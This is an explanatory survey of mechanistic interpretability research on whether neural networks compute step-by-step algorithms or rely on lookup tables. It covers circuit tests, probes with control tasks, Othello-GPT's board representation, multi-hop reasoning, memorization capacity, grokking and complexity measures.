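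The same ambiguity arises even in a network whose algorithm is fully known. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer built from a written program that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections supplies only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. This connection seems unnecessary when its activations are replaced with those from another input, which leaves the position information intact, but essential when they are set to zero, which destroys it. They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". A drop in faithfulness on new prompts is therefore informative only if the ablation method stays the same.

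### Worst-case inputs

Averages can hide prompts on which a circuit fails badly. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits for such prompts. One was the indirect-object circuit. Another, also from GPT-2 small, completes phrases such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third, from a small four-layer model, predicts which parameter comes next in the description of a Python function.

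The test for each circuit combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others that supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. It compared the circuit's predictions with the model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model is certain of one word, a divergence of 5 means the circuit gives that word a probability of about 1 in 150.

In a matched test, the two prompts in each pair differed only in the details that matter for the task, such as the names. In a mixed test, they could also differ in other details, such as the place and the object.

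| Circuit | Matched: average | Matched: worst | Mixed: average | Mixed: worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Function parameters | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The later-year circuit held up best. Even in the ten worst mixed pairs, its most likely answer was the same as the model's.

The mixed results for the indirect-object circuit are harder to interpret. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that the three-step algorithm never uses the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter. But KL divergence takes every possible next word into account, while Wang and colleagues had tried to explain only the choice between the two names. In the worst pair, the circuit's top prediction was "them" and the model's was "Tiffany".

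The matched test provides clearer evidence of failure. In all ten of the worst pairs listed, the circuit chose the wrong name. In one prompt, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives away a necklace. The model named Stephen as the recipient, but the circuit named Jacob.

The indirect-object circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace, possibly because romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. This explanation is only a guess, since the prompts used just eight objects and four of the ten worst mixed pairs involved a basketball.

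A random sample may miss the worst input, but it lets us put an upper bound on how common bad inputs are. Suppose we draw 1,282 pairs independently and find the divergence that 96% of them do not exceed. We can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of all possible pairs stay within that limit.

### Statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), devised five tests of whether a circuit has the properties that researchers claim for it. Each test rejects its null hypothesis only if the data would be sufficiently unlikely were that hypothesis true. In the first three tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so the circuit passes unless the test rejects the hypothesis. In the last two, the circuit passes only if the test rejects the null hypothesis.

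| Test | Null hypothesis | Published circuits that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence | The circuit and the model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a prompt | None |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the scores of what remains are unrelated to the full model's | Repeated text |
| Minimality | Removing a connection from the circuit matters more than removing a randomly added one | Repeated text, function parameters |
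| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | All four, depending on the size of the random circuits |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | All four against random circuits from the rest of the model |

The four published circuits were the three from *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* and one that continues repeated text. Two other circuits, from networks built from written programs, passed all three strict tests, so a real circuit can pass them. Neither of the circuits from GPT-2 small passed any of the three. The caption to the results of the first three tests reverses the meaning of a pass, but the paper's text makes clear which circuits passed.

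The circuits were still much better than random ones. Those for indirect objects and later years were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the later-year circuit, and about a fifth from the indirect-object circuit, without making either less faithful.

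Passing the strict tests is limited evidence for a circuit, because a test with too little data would rarely reject one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real fault. They also used prompts from earlier work on these circuits, so a circuit could pass all five tests and still fail on prompts like those of Nainani and colleagues.

### Arithmetic in digits and in words

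Researchers can also derive a circuit from one version of a task and check whether the network uses it for another. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 language models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights. They wrote 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals".

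For each format, the researchers estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to a model's preference for its answer to "44 + 22" over its answer to "44 − 22". They took the 1% of neurons with the highest average contributions as that format's circuit. Because this method uses the model's own answers, right or wrong, it works even in formats where the model usually fails. To measure the overlap between two formats' circuits, they divided the number of shared neurons by the number that appeared in at least one of the circuits.

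| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 (p = 0.003) |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 (p = 0.04) |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (p = 0.10) |

An overlap of 0.145 means about a quarter of the neurons in the numeric circuit were also in the English one. Two random sets of this size would share about 1%.

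Models with more overlap were more accurate in English and Spanish, but the correlation in Italian was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that Italian is different, because with only 13 models the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are wide and overlap, running from about 0.34 to 0.92 for English and from about −0.11 to 0.81 for Italian. Most models also got so few Italian problems right that accuracy varied little between them.

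A correlation between models could arise because better models have both more overlap and higher accuracy. Comparing problems within the same model avoids this difficulty. In English, 12 of the 13 models relied significantly more on the numeric circuit for problems they got right than for those they got wrong. The same was true of 11 models in Spanish and 9 in Italian. When a model barely used the numeric circuit, its answer was almost always wrong, but using the circuit did not guarantee a right answer.

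If the models had stored a separate lookup table for English problems, we would expect them to answer some of those problems correctly without the numeric circuit. They rarely did, which is evidence that the two formats share a procedure. But that procedure need not be a general algorithm. A shared set of heuristics, like those Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B, could produce the same overlap, and De Varda and colleagues note that their method identifies which neurons two formats share but not what those neurons compute. Low overlap on a failed problem also doesn't show that the model adds by lookup, since it may have failed to turn the words into numbers before adding.

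## Finding intermediate steps in a network's activations

A stepwise algorithm has to compute intermediate variables, which a lookup table does not need. For example, a network that adds 17, 25 and 31 from left to right has to compute 42 before 73. We should therefore be able to read the 42 from the network's activations in an earlier layer than the answer, and changing the 42 should change the answer.

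*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes taking a network apart and asking what each part does from choosing a concept and looking for the parts that represent it. The search for partial results starts from a concept, so it can miss a step that nobody thought of, such as the angles in the modular-addition network.

### Probes and their controls

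A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations, while keeping the network's weights fixed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible value of the property and picks the value with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe adds at least one hidden layer.

An accurate probe may be computing the intermediate step itself. Suppose a network represents 17 and 25 separately but never adds them. A powerful enough probe could learn to add them, and its accuracy would wrongly suggest that the network had computed 42.

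Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe is memorizing its answers. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag, like a lookup table. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

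| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear one could have reached that accuracy mostly by memorizing. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

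*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks of growing size. Before each new block, both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a label with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. If a property is easy to read from the activations, the probe learns it from few examples and most of the labels take few bits to send.

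On ELMo's first layer, a nonlinear probe correctly predicted 97.5% of the real tags and 91.9% of the random ones. The code lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the word representations below that layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags still had a longer code, at 302 kilobits compared with 173.

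Using control tasks means assuming that a probe's success on random labels is due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption, because a network's activations may already make words easy to tell apart. Its prompt-based probe scored 74% on random tags, which would make it look unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

A control probe also needs access to any shortcut the real probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a written chain of reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting how early a state comes. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position and trains control probes on those. All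 50 real probes beat their controls, so they were detecting more than position.

Even with a good control, it can be hard to say what counts as a high score. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares each score with a floor, which is how well simple inputs alone predict the property, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input predicts it. In one experiment, small transformers combined the results of several simulated studies, and probes predicted a quantity that depends on how much the studies really differ. On a new kind of data, the share of variance that the probes explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data were less informative, not because the network's representation was worse. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probes recovered 78% of the distance between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it.

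None of these controls shows whether the network uses the information the probe reads. For example, in the three-unit network from the discussion of the subspace illusion, the first unit holds the input exactly but has no effect on the output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier probing studies often made claims without checking them by intervention, and suggests that this encouraged researchers to turn to causal methods.

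### A board inside an Othello network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, which may have changed several times since the players placed them.

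Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal Othello moves from lists of moves such as "C5" and "D6", without giving it the board or the rules. After it trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A second network, trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so it had not simply stored whole games.

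A network that follows the rules step by step would work out the board first and then the legal moves. Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the best results for any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 73.3% | 79.6% |
| Nonlinear | 74.6% | 98.3% |

For comparison, a probe can read nearly three-quarters of the squares from an untrained network with random weights, partly because most squares are often empty and partly because even a random network preserves some information about the moves. Training the network made little difference to the linear probe's accuracy but a large difference to the nonlinear probe's, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

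Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network, which plays both sides in turn, represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The earlier probes had been trained to classify discs as black or white instead. A linear probe for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6% accuracy. Converting "mine" to "black" also requires knowing whose turn it is, and no weighted sum can combine the two facts, because "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. The nonlinear probe had been making this conversion itself.

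We can put these results on a scale like Garg's. Guessing the most common colour for each square at each point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy, and the highest possible accuracy is 100% because the moves determine the board. In the tests by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, a linear probe for black and white reached 75% at best, about 35% of the possible improvement over guessing. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" achieved 99% of the possible improvement.

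### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted both missed legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors, measured against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked at least as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, which a network relying on memorized positions could not have looked up. On those boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

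Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got similar results just by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit, and removing a disc left 0.02.

Li and colleagues had to make these edits in several layers, because after an edit to a single layer, later layers still had access to the moves and could restore the original colour. Editing five layers in succession worked best. So the internal board affects the predictions, but the moves also affect them by other routes.

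The evidence that the network works out the board before the legal moves is mixed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg compared the earliest layer at which the probe read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest at which the network's provisional predictions included exactly the legal moves. In the first half of the game, the legal moves generally did not appear at an earlier layer than the board. From about move 30 onwards, they increasingly did. This also happened when the researchers required the probe to read only 90% of the squares correctly, or only the squares that make the moves legal.

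Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to find them with simpler rules. But editing its internal board still worked, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest that the network has more than one circuit for finding legal moves, or that it computes a rough prediction in early layers and uses the board to refine it in later ones.

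### How the network works out the board

Othello-GPT can't update the board after every move, as a person following a game would, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. At each move, a layer can use only what earlier layers computed about previous moves, so the finished board from the last move comes too late to help compute the next one. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a network with a single layer. The fact that a probe can read the board is therefore no evidence that the network updates it move by move.

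The network can identify empty squares from the list of moves, because a square stops being empty once someone plays there. Attention heads in the first layer copy over which squares have been played. After these heads run, a probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones rises from 76.8% to 98.9%.

Working out who owns each disc is harder. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, presents evidence that the network uses many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. One neuron in the second layer activates if a player has just played A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs. It then shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". It does not respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the result. More generally, the network's record of a square often swings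 back and forth over the first few layers before it settles.

The step from the board to the legal moves looks similar. Any of 1,036 patterns can make a move legal, each consisting of an empty square, a line of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own discs at the end. The researchers found 610 neurons that detect groups of these patterns almost perfectly. Neurons in three layers covered about 75% of the patterns. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which helps because edge and corner squares are legal more often later in the game.

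Unlike a lookup table of positions, such a collection has detectors that each work on an enormous number of boards, and a complete set of 1,036 perfect detectors would identify every legal move without error. But it isn't a compact algorithm either, because it has no shared step that applies the same rule at every square. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses a bag of heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains a compact algorithm.

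Commenters on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* pointed out that this may be close to the best a transformer of this shape can do. It has to check every square in a single pass, so even a rule that applied everywhere would need a separate copy for each place on the board. If so, the architecture explains the lack of sharing, and we can't conclude that training missed a better solution.

### Whether the board carries over to new tasks

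A network that has learned the board as a general description of the game should be able to use it to answer other questions about the game. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving each board a random label of 0 or 1, retraining networks on a small number of labelled games, and examining their predictions for other games. A network should give the same label to different lists of moves that lead to the same board, and its predictions for lists that lead to different boards should tend to differ over many such experiments.

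The scores below are for networks trained to predict Othello moves and for untrained networks of the same design. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the predictions carry no information about the board.

| Network | Same board, same label: untrained | Trained | Different boards kept apart: untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
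| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Learning to predict moves made all five types of network worse at distinguishing between different boards. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards with the same legal moves, because their original training rewarded only legal moves. In every network, predictions were more alike for two different boards with the same legal moves than for two with different legal moves. A network retrained to output the board itself often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

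This is compatible with a probe accuracy of 99.6% because the two methods measure different things. Training a probe finds the direction that best predicts the board, while retraining the network shows which features it relies on when the data leave several options open. The random-label task is also strange, since no rule about Othello connects the labels. Vafa and colleagues therefore tried more natural questions, such as which colour has more discs. The networks that did better on the random-label test also tended to do better on these.

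Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, then retrained it to predict the force on each planet. The forces it predicted implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. Kepler predicted orbits accurately without a theory of forces, so accurate prediction does not require force as an intermediate variable. This network evidently did not represent force in a usable form.

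### Networks that compute in steps

Some small transformers compute partial results in an order that researchers can follow. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, studied one that finds paths through trees. Its input is a shuffled list of the tree's connections, the root and a goal node, and it has to output the path from the root to the goal. The network works backwards from the goal, and each layer finds the parent of the node that the previous layer reached.

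This procedure works for any arrangement of the tree, but the number of layers limits how far it can climb. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time, stores these partial paths at input positions it doesn't otherwise need, and then joins them. Brinkmann and colleagues supported this account with probes and interventions.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied models that track the order of a set of objects through a series of rearrangements. The models combine neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, so a series of 64 needs only six rounds. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* had predicted this kind of shortcut. A probe for the most obvious intermediate results, the orders after each successive rearrangement, could miss these steps even though the models' method is general.

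Other models in the same study first computed, as a heuristic, whether the overall rearrangement was equivalent to an odd or an even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible final orders. They then used the pairwise method to narrow down the rest. A probe could detect the odd-or-even property, and an intervention could confirm that it mattered, without revealing the rest of the algorithm. Models that used only the pairwise method tended to generalize better.

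There is also evidence of intermediate steps in Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine that was not built for interpretability research. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that its network represents the best moves for later turns while choosing the current one, and that in some positions its choice depends on these representations. This is evidence that the network looks ahead in those positions, but it may still use heuristics in others.

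### Questions that need two facts

To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a language model can first identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts. A model that writes out its reasoning can name him before answering, but one that answers immediately has to identify him within its activations.

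In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this with invented facts, so that they knew exactly what the network had seen. They trained transformers on single facts and on some of the conclusions that follow from them. The two tasks were composition, as in the singer example, and comparison, such as deciding which of two people is older from their ages. In both tasks, the networks learned to draw new conclusions only through grokking, long after they had fitted the training data.

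The harder test used facts that the networks had learned individually but had never needed for a two-step conclusion in training. The networks could compare these facts but could not compose them. Wang, Yue and colleagues traced the difference to where the networks look facts up. When the task is to compare two ages, the lower layers retrieve both at once and the upper layers compare them. When the task is to compose two facts, the lower layers find the bridge entity that links them and the upper layers retrieve the second fact, so the network needs a copy of that fact in its upper layers. Nothing in training leads the network to store a copy there if the fact never appears as a second step.

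So the composition network passes all the tests for an intermediate variable, but its algorithm works only for facts it used in compositions during training. The steps are general, but the stored facts they use are not available at every step. When Wang, Yue and colleagues made the layers share weights, which lets upper layers use facts stored in lower ones, composition generalized better.

Large language models show signs of the same problem. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, found substantial evidence that models retrieve the bridge entity, but only moderate evidence that they then use it to find the second fact. Larger models were better at retrieving the bridge but not clearly better at using it. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues proposed that models sometimes identify the bridge in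 a layer that is too late for the remaining layers to retrieve the second fact. They took activations from a later layer, copied them back into an earlier one, and let the model continue. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. (They tried many combinations of layers for each question, so this is not a way to get 66% of them right in practice.)

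A model can answer correctly without using the bridge. If its training text often mentions a song together with the singer's mother, it can learn to link the song directly to the mother, which amounts to a lookup table entry for the whole question. A follow-up study by Yang and colleagues excluded questions where this seemed likely. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year.

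Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) avoided the problem by teaching models invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, they report that models could not combine two newly taught facts without writing out the steps, but could combine a new fact with one learned in ordinary training. This shows that the failure on invented facts doesn't generalize to all two-step questions.

Claude 3.5 Haiku used both an intermediate step and a direct association to answer a single question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas between the question and the answer, and when they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed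 Texas.

Newer models answer more of these questions without writing out intermediate steps. In a January 2026 post, Ryan Greenblatt reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered about 60% of a set of two-step questions correctly, compared with about 10% for GPT-4. Many of the questions linked unrelated facts through a number, for example by asking which chemical element has an atomic number equal to a person's age at death, so the models are unlikely to have seen the combinations before. These scores make direct lookup an unlikely explanation, but they measure only the answers and don't show how the models find and use the intermediate number.

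## Measuring whether a solution is shorter than a table

Unlike decoding or swapping internal states, measuring description length doesn't require guessing which steps a network takes. If a solution takes fewer bits to describe than a table of the same cases, it must use some of the same information for more than one case.

The full table for addition modulo 113 takes 87,000 bits, of which the training answers account for about 26,000. In Python, the rule is (a+b)%113, which has nine characters and takes 72 bits. That is shorter than a table of 11 or more pairs.

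The rule takes more bits to describe in a network, because a network has no remainder operation. The rotation algorithm needs the sine and cosine of every number at each key frequency, once in the embedding and again in the output weights. With five frequencies, that makes 2,260 coordinates. If eight bits are precise enough for each, they take about 18,000 bits, as many as a table uses to store the answers to 2,650 pairs. The number of coordinates grows in proportion to the modulus, but the size of the table grows slightly faster than the square of the modulus, so the table is shorter for small moduli.

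| Modulus | Bits for the full table | Bits for the coordinates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 | 2,400 | 3,700 |
| 31 | 4,800 | 5,000 |
| 59 | 20,500 | 9,400 |
| 113 | 87,000 | 18,000 |

Counting the weights that multiply the coordinates would move the crossover to a larger modulus, while storing the coordinates less precisely would move it to a smaller one.

### How much a network can store

We can rule out a lookup table if it is too big to fit in the network's weights. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much fits by training small language models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 704 bits and no pattern to learn. The researchers used code lengths, like those in Voita and Titov's probes, to calculate how many bits it would take to write down the sequences with the model's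 help. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorized.

Each model memorized more as the datasets grew, until it reached a plateau. The plateau was about 3.6 bits per weight across models with 100,000 to 20 million weights. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights, such as Llama3-8B, could memorize about 29 billion bits.

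| Largest numbers added | Pairs | Bits for the table | Compared with capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 digits | 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 0.04% |
| 4 digits | 10⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 5% |
| 5 digits | 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 6 times |
| 6 digits | 10¹² | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 730 times |

By this estimate, the model could store every sum of two numbers below 1,000, but not every sum of two numbers with up to five digits. Applying the estimate to a model this large means extrapolating 400-fold in size from the models Morris and colleagues measured. They describe their figure as a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

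Other estimates are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found 2 bits per weight when a model saw each fact 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per weight for random labels in another family of transformers. At any of these rates, the four-digit table would still fit and the five-digit table would not.

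Eight billion 16-bit weights can hold at most 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, which is less than the five-digit table needs. But a table that stored pairs such as 52 + 31 and 31 + 52 as one entry would be half as long and could fit in principle, so the case against a five-digit table depends partly on the measurements. The six-digit table is far too big even with this saving. A collection of heuristics could take much less space, so none of this rules one out.

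The small modular-addition network has enough capacity to memorize the full table, so capacity can't rule out a lookup. At 3.6 bits per weight, its 226,000 weights could hold about 810,000 bits, over nine times the size of the table. Even at 0.8 bits per weight, they could hold the table twice.

Morris and colleagues also studied models trained on real text. To separate memorization from general knowledge of language, they compared each model with a larger reference model trained on more text. If the reference model needs 10 bits to encode a training passage and the model under study needs only 2, the 8-bit difference counts as memorization. An answer that the reference model can also predict, such as the result of a simple calculation, adds little to the memorization total.

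The models memorized text until they reached their capacity, and then began to generalize. Morris and colleagues mention the theory that a full model has to share information between examples to save space. That theory can't explain why the modular-addition network generalizes, because its training answers take up only about 3% of its estimated capacity. Weight decay is a more likely cause, since it acts even when a network has plenty of unused capacity.

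### The size of the weights

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) measured solutions by their parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They called a circuit efficient if it produces high scores for the right answers with a small norm, so weight decay favours efficient circuits.

Memorizing another training pair should require larger weights, but a rule that already covers the pair needs no change. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size, and the rule more efficient above it. Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorized. They trained others on large datasets and checked that these used the rule by confirming that over 95% of the size of their scores came from the expected waves. As the dataset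 grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm to produce scores of a given size, while the norm of the rule-based networks stayed the same.

The theory also predicted that a network could lose a rule it had learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs and then continued training on only some of them. When the remaining set was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, although no training example contradicted the rule. They call this ungrokking. Accuracy changed sharply at a dataset size that did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicted. They found the same pattern on many other tasks.

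Near the critical size, the rule and the memorized cases should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six showed "semi-grokking", in which accuracy on unseen pairs rises late but levels off well short of 100%, at 83% in one network. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully, and the researchers guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have done the same with more training.

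The rule needs no more parameter norm as the training set grows, which is better evidence of an algorithm than the grokking curve is. Varma and colleagues reproduced grokking in a simulation with two lookup tables of adjustable strength, one correct on all inputs and the other only on the training inputs. The fully correct table only had to be more efficient and slower to learn.

Efficiency also varied considerably with the random starting weights, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some that used the rule. The theory assumes no intermediate solutions between memorizing and the rule, which may not hold where heuristics are useful. It also relies on weight decay, so it doesn't fully explain grokking in networks trained without it. Varma and colleagues speculate that some other effect of training favours efficient circuits in those networks.

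### Compressing the weights

A network's norm doesn't measure how many bits are needed to describe its weights, because small weights can still contain a lot of detail. Compressing the weights and measuring the file size is more direct, but ordinary compression reveals little because the weights contain random noise left over from their starting values and from training. This noise takes up most of the file, so the file size hardly changes as the network learns.

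DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, dealt with this by discarding detail that the network doesn't need:

1. Approximate each weight matrix with fewer independent patterns, if this saves space.
2. Round the remaining numbers to multiples of a fixed step.
3. Check that the training loss has changed by less than a chosen limit.
4. Compress the result with bzip2, a standard file compressor.
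5. Repeat with other settings and keep the smallest file that passes the check.

They measured the compressed size of transformers learning to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 113. In networks that generalized, the compressed size rose while they memorized the training pairs and fell as they generalized. Networks trained without weight decay or other regularization never generalized, and their compressed size stayed high. Both results are what we would expect if networks generalize by replacing a table with a compact rule.

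The main experiments allowed the loss to change by up to 1, which is a lot when blind guessing gives a loss of 4.7, but the rise and fall also appeared with other limits. The compression method mattered more. When DeMoss and colleagues only rounded the weights, the files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall disappeared for addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay alone.

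A network's compressed size can fall during training and still end up larger than the table. DeMoss and colleagues report files 30 to 40 times smaller than ordinary compression produces. Their addition network has about 226,000 weights, or 7.2 million bits at 32 bits each. If ordinary compression barely shrinks them, the best files contain roughly 180,000 to 240,000 bits, at least twice as many as the full table. This rough estimate suggests that the method detects the change to a simpler solution, but that its compressed files are still much longer than the rule.

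The files were also too large to guarantee that the networks would generalize. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new inputs is at most

training error + √((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the length of the network's description and n is the number of training examples. With 2,554 training pairs for addition, the square root stays below 1 only if K is less than about 5,100 bits. None of the networks compressed far enough to give a useful guarantee, although some of them answered every held-out pair correctly.

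### The local learning coefficient

Another way to measure complexity is to ask how precisely training has to set the weights. Take a trained network at a minimum of the loss, and consider all nearby weights that raise the loss by no more than c. As c gets smaller, the volume V(c) of this region shrinks approximately as

V(c) ∝ c^λ

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced the exponent λ as a measure of a network's complexity.

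Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its loss is w². The loss is at most c when w is between −√c and √c, a range of length 2√c, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range is wider and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A network can therefore have many weights but a small λ.

The local learning coefficient λ is related to description length because halving c divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying weights inside the smaller region takes about λ more bits. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) makes this connection precise by proving that there is a code that describes the network, then the data given that network, and whose excess length for large datasets depends on λ.

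Researchers estimate λ in a network with thousands of weights because they can't measure the volume directly. They take many small random steps near the trained weights, with a pull towards low loss, and record how much the loss rises on average. The estimate depends on the size of the steps and the strength of the pull. For a network learning addition modulo 53, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) chose these settings by searching a 5 × 5 grid.

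*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a hackathon project, compared networks that had learned modular addition with networks that had memorized a random table. The table's only pattern was that a and b gave the same answer in either order. The learning coefficient grew in proportion to the modulus for addition and roughly with the square of the table's width for memorization. For random tables up to 25 × 25, it was almost exactly the number of memorized cases plus a constant.

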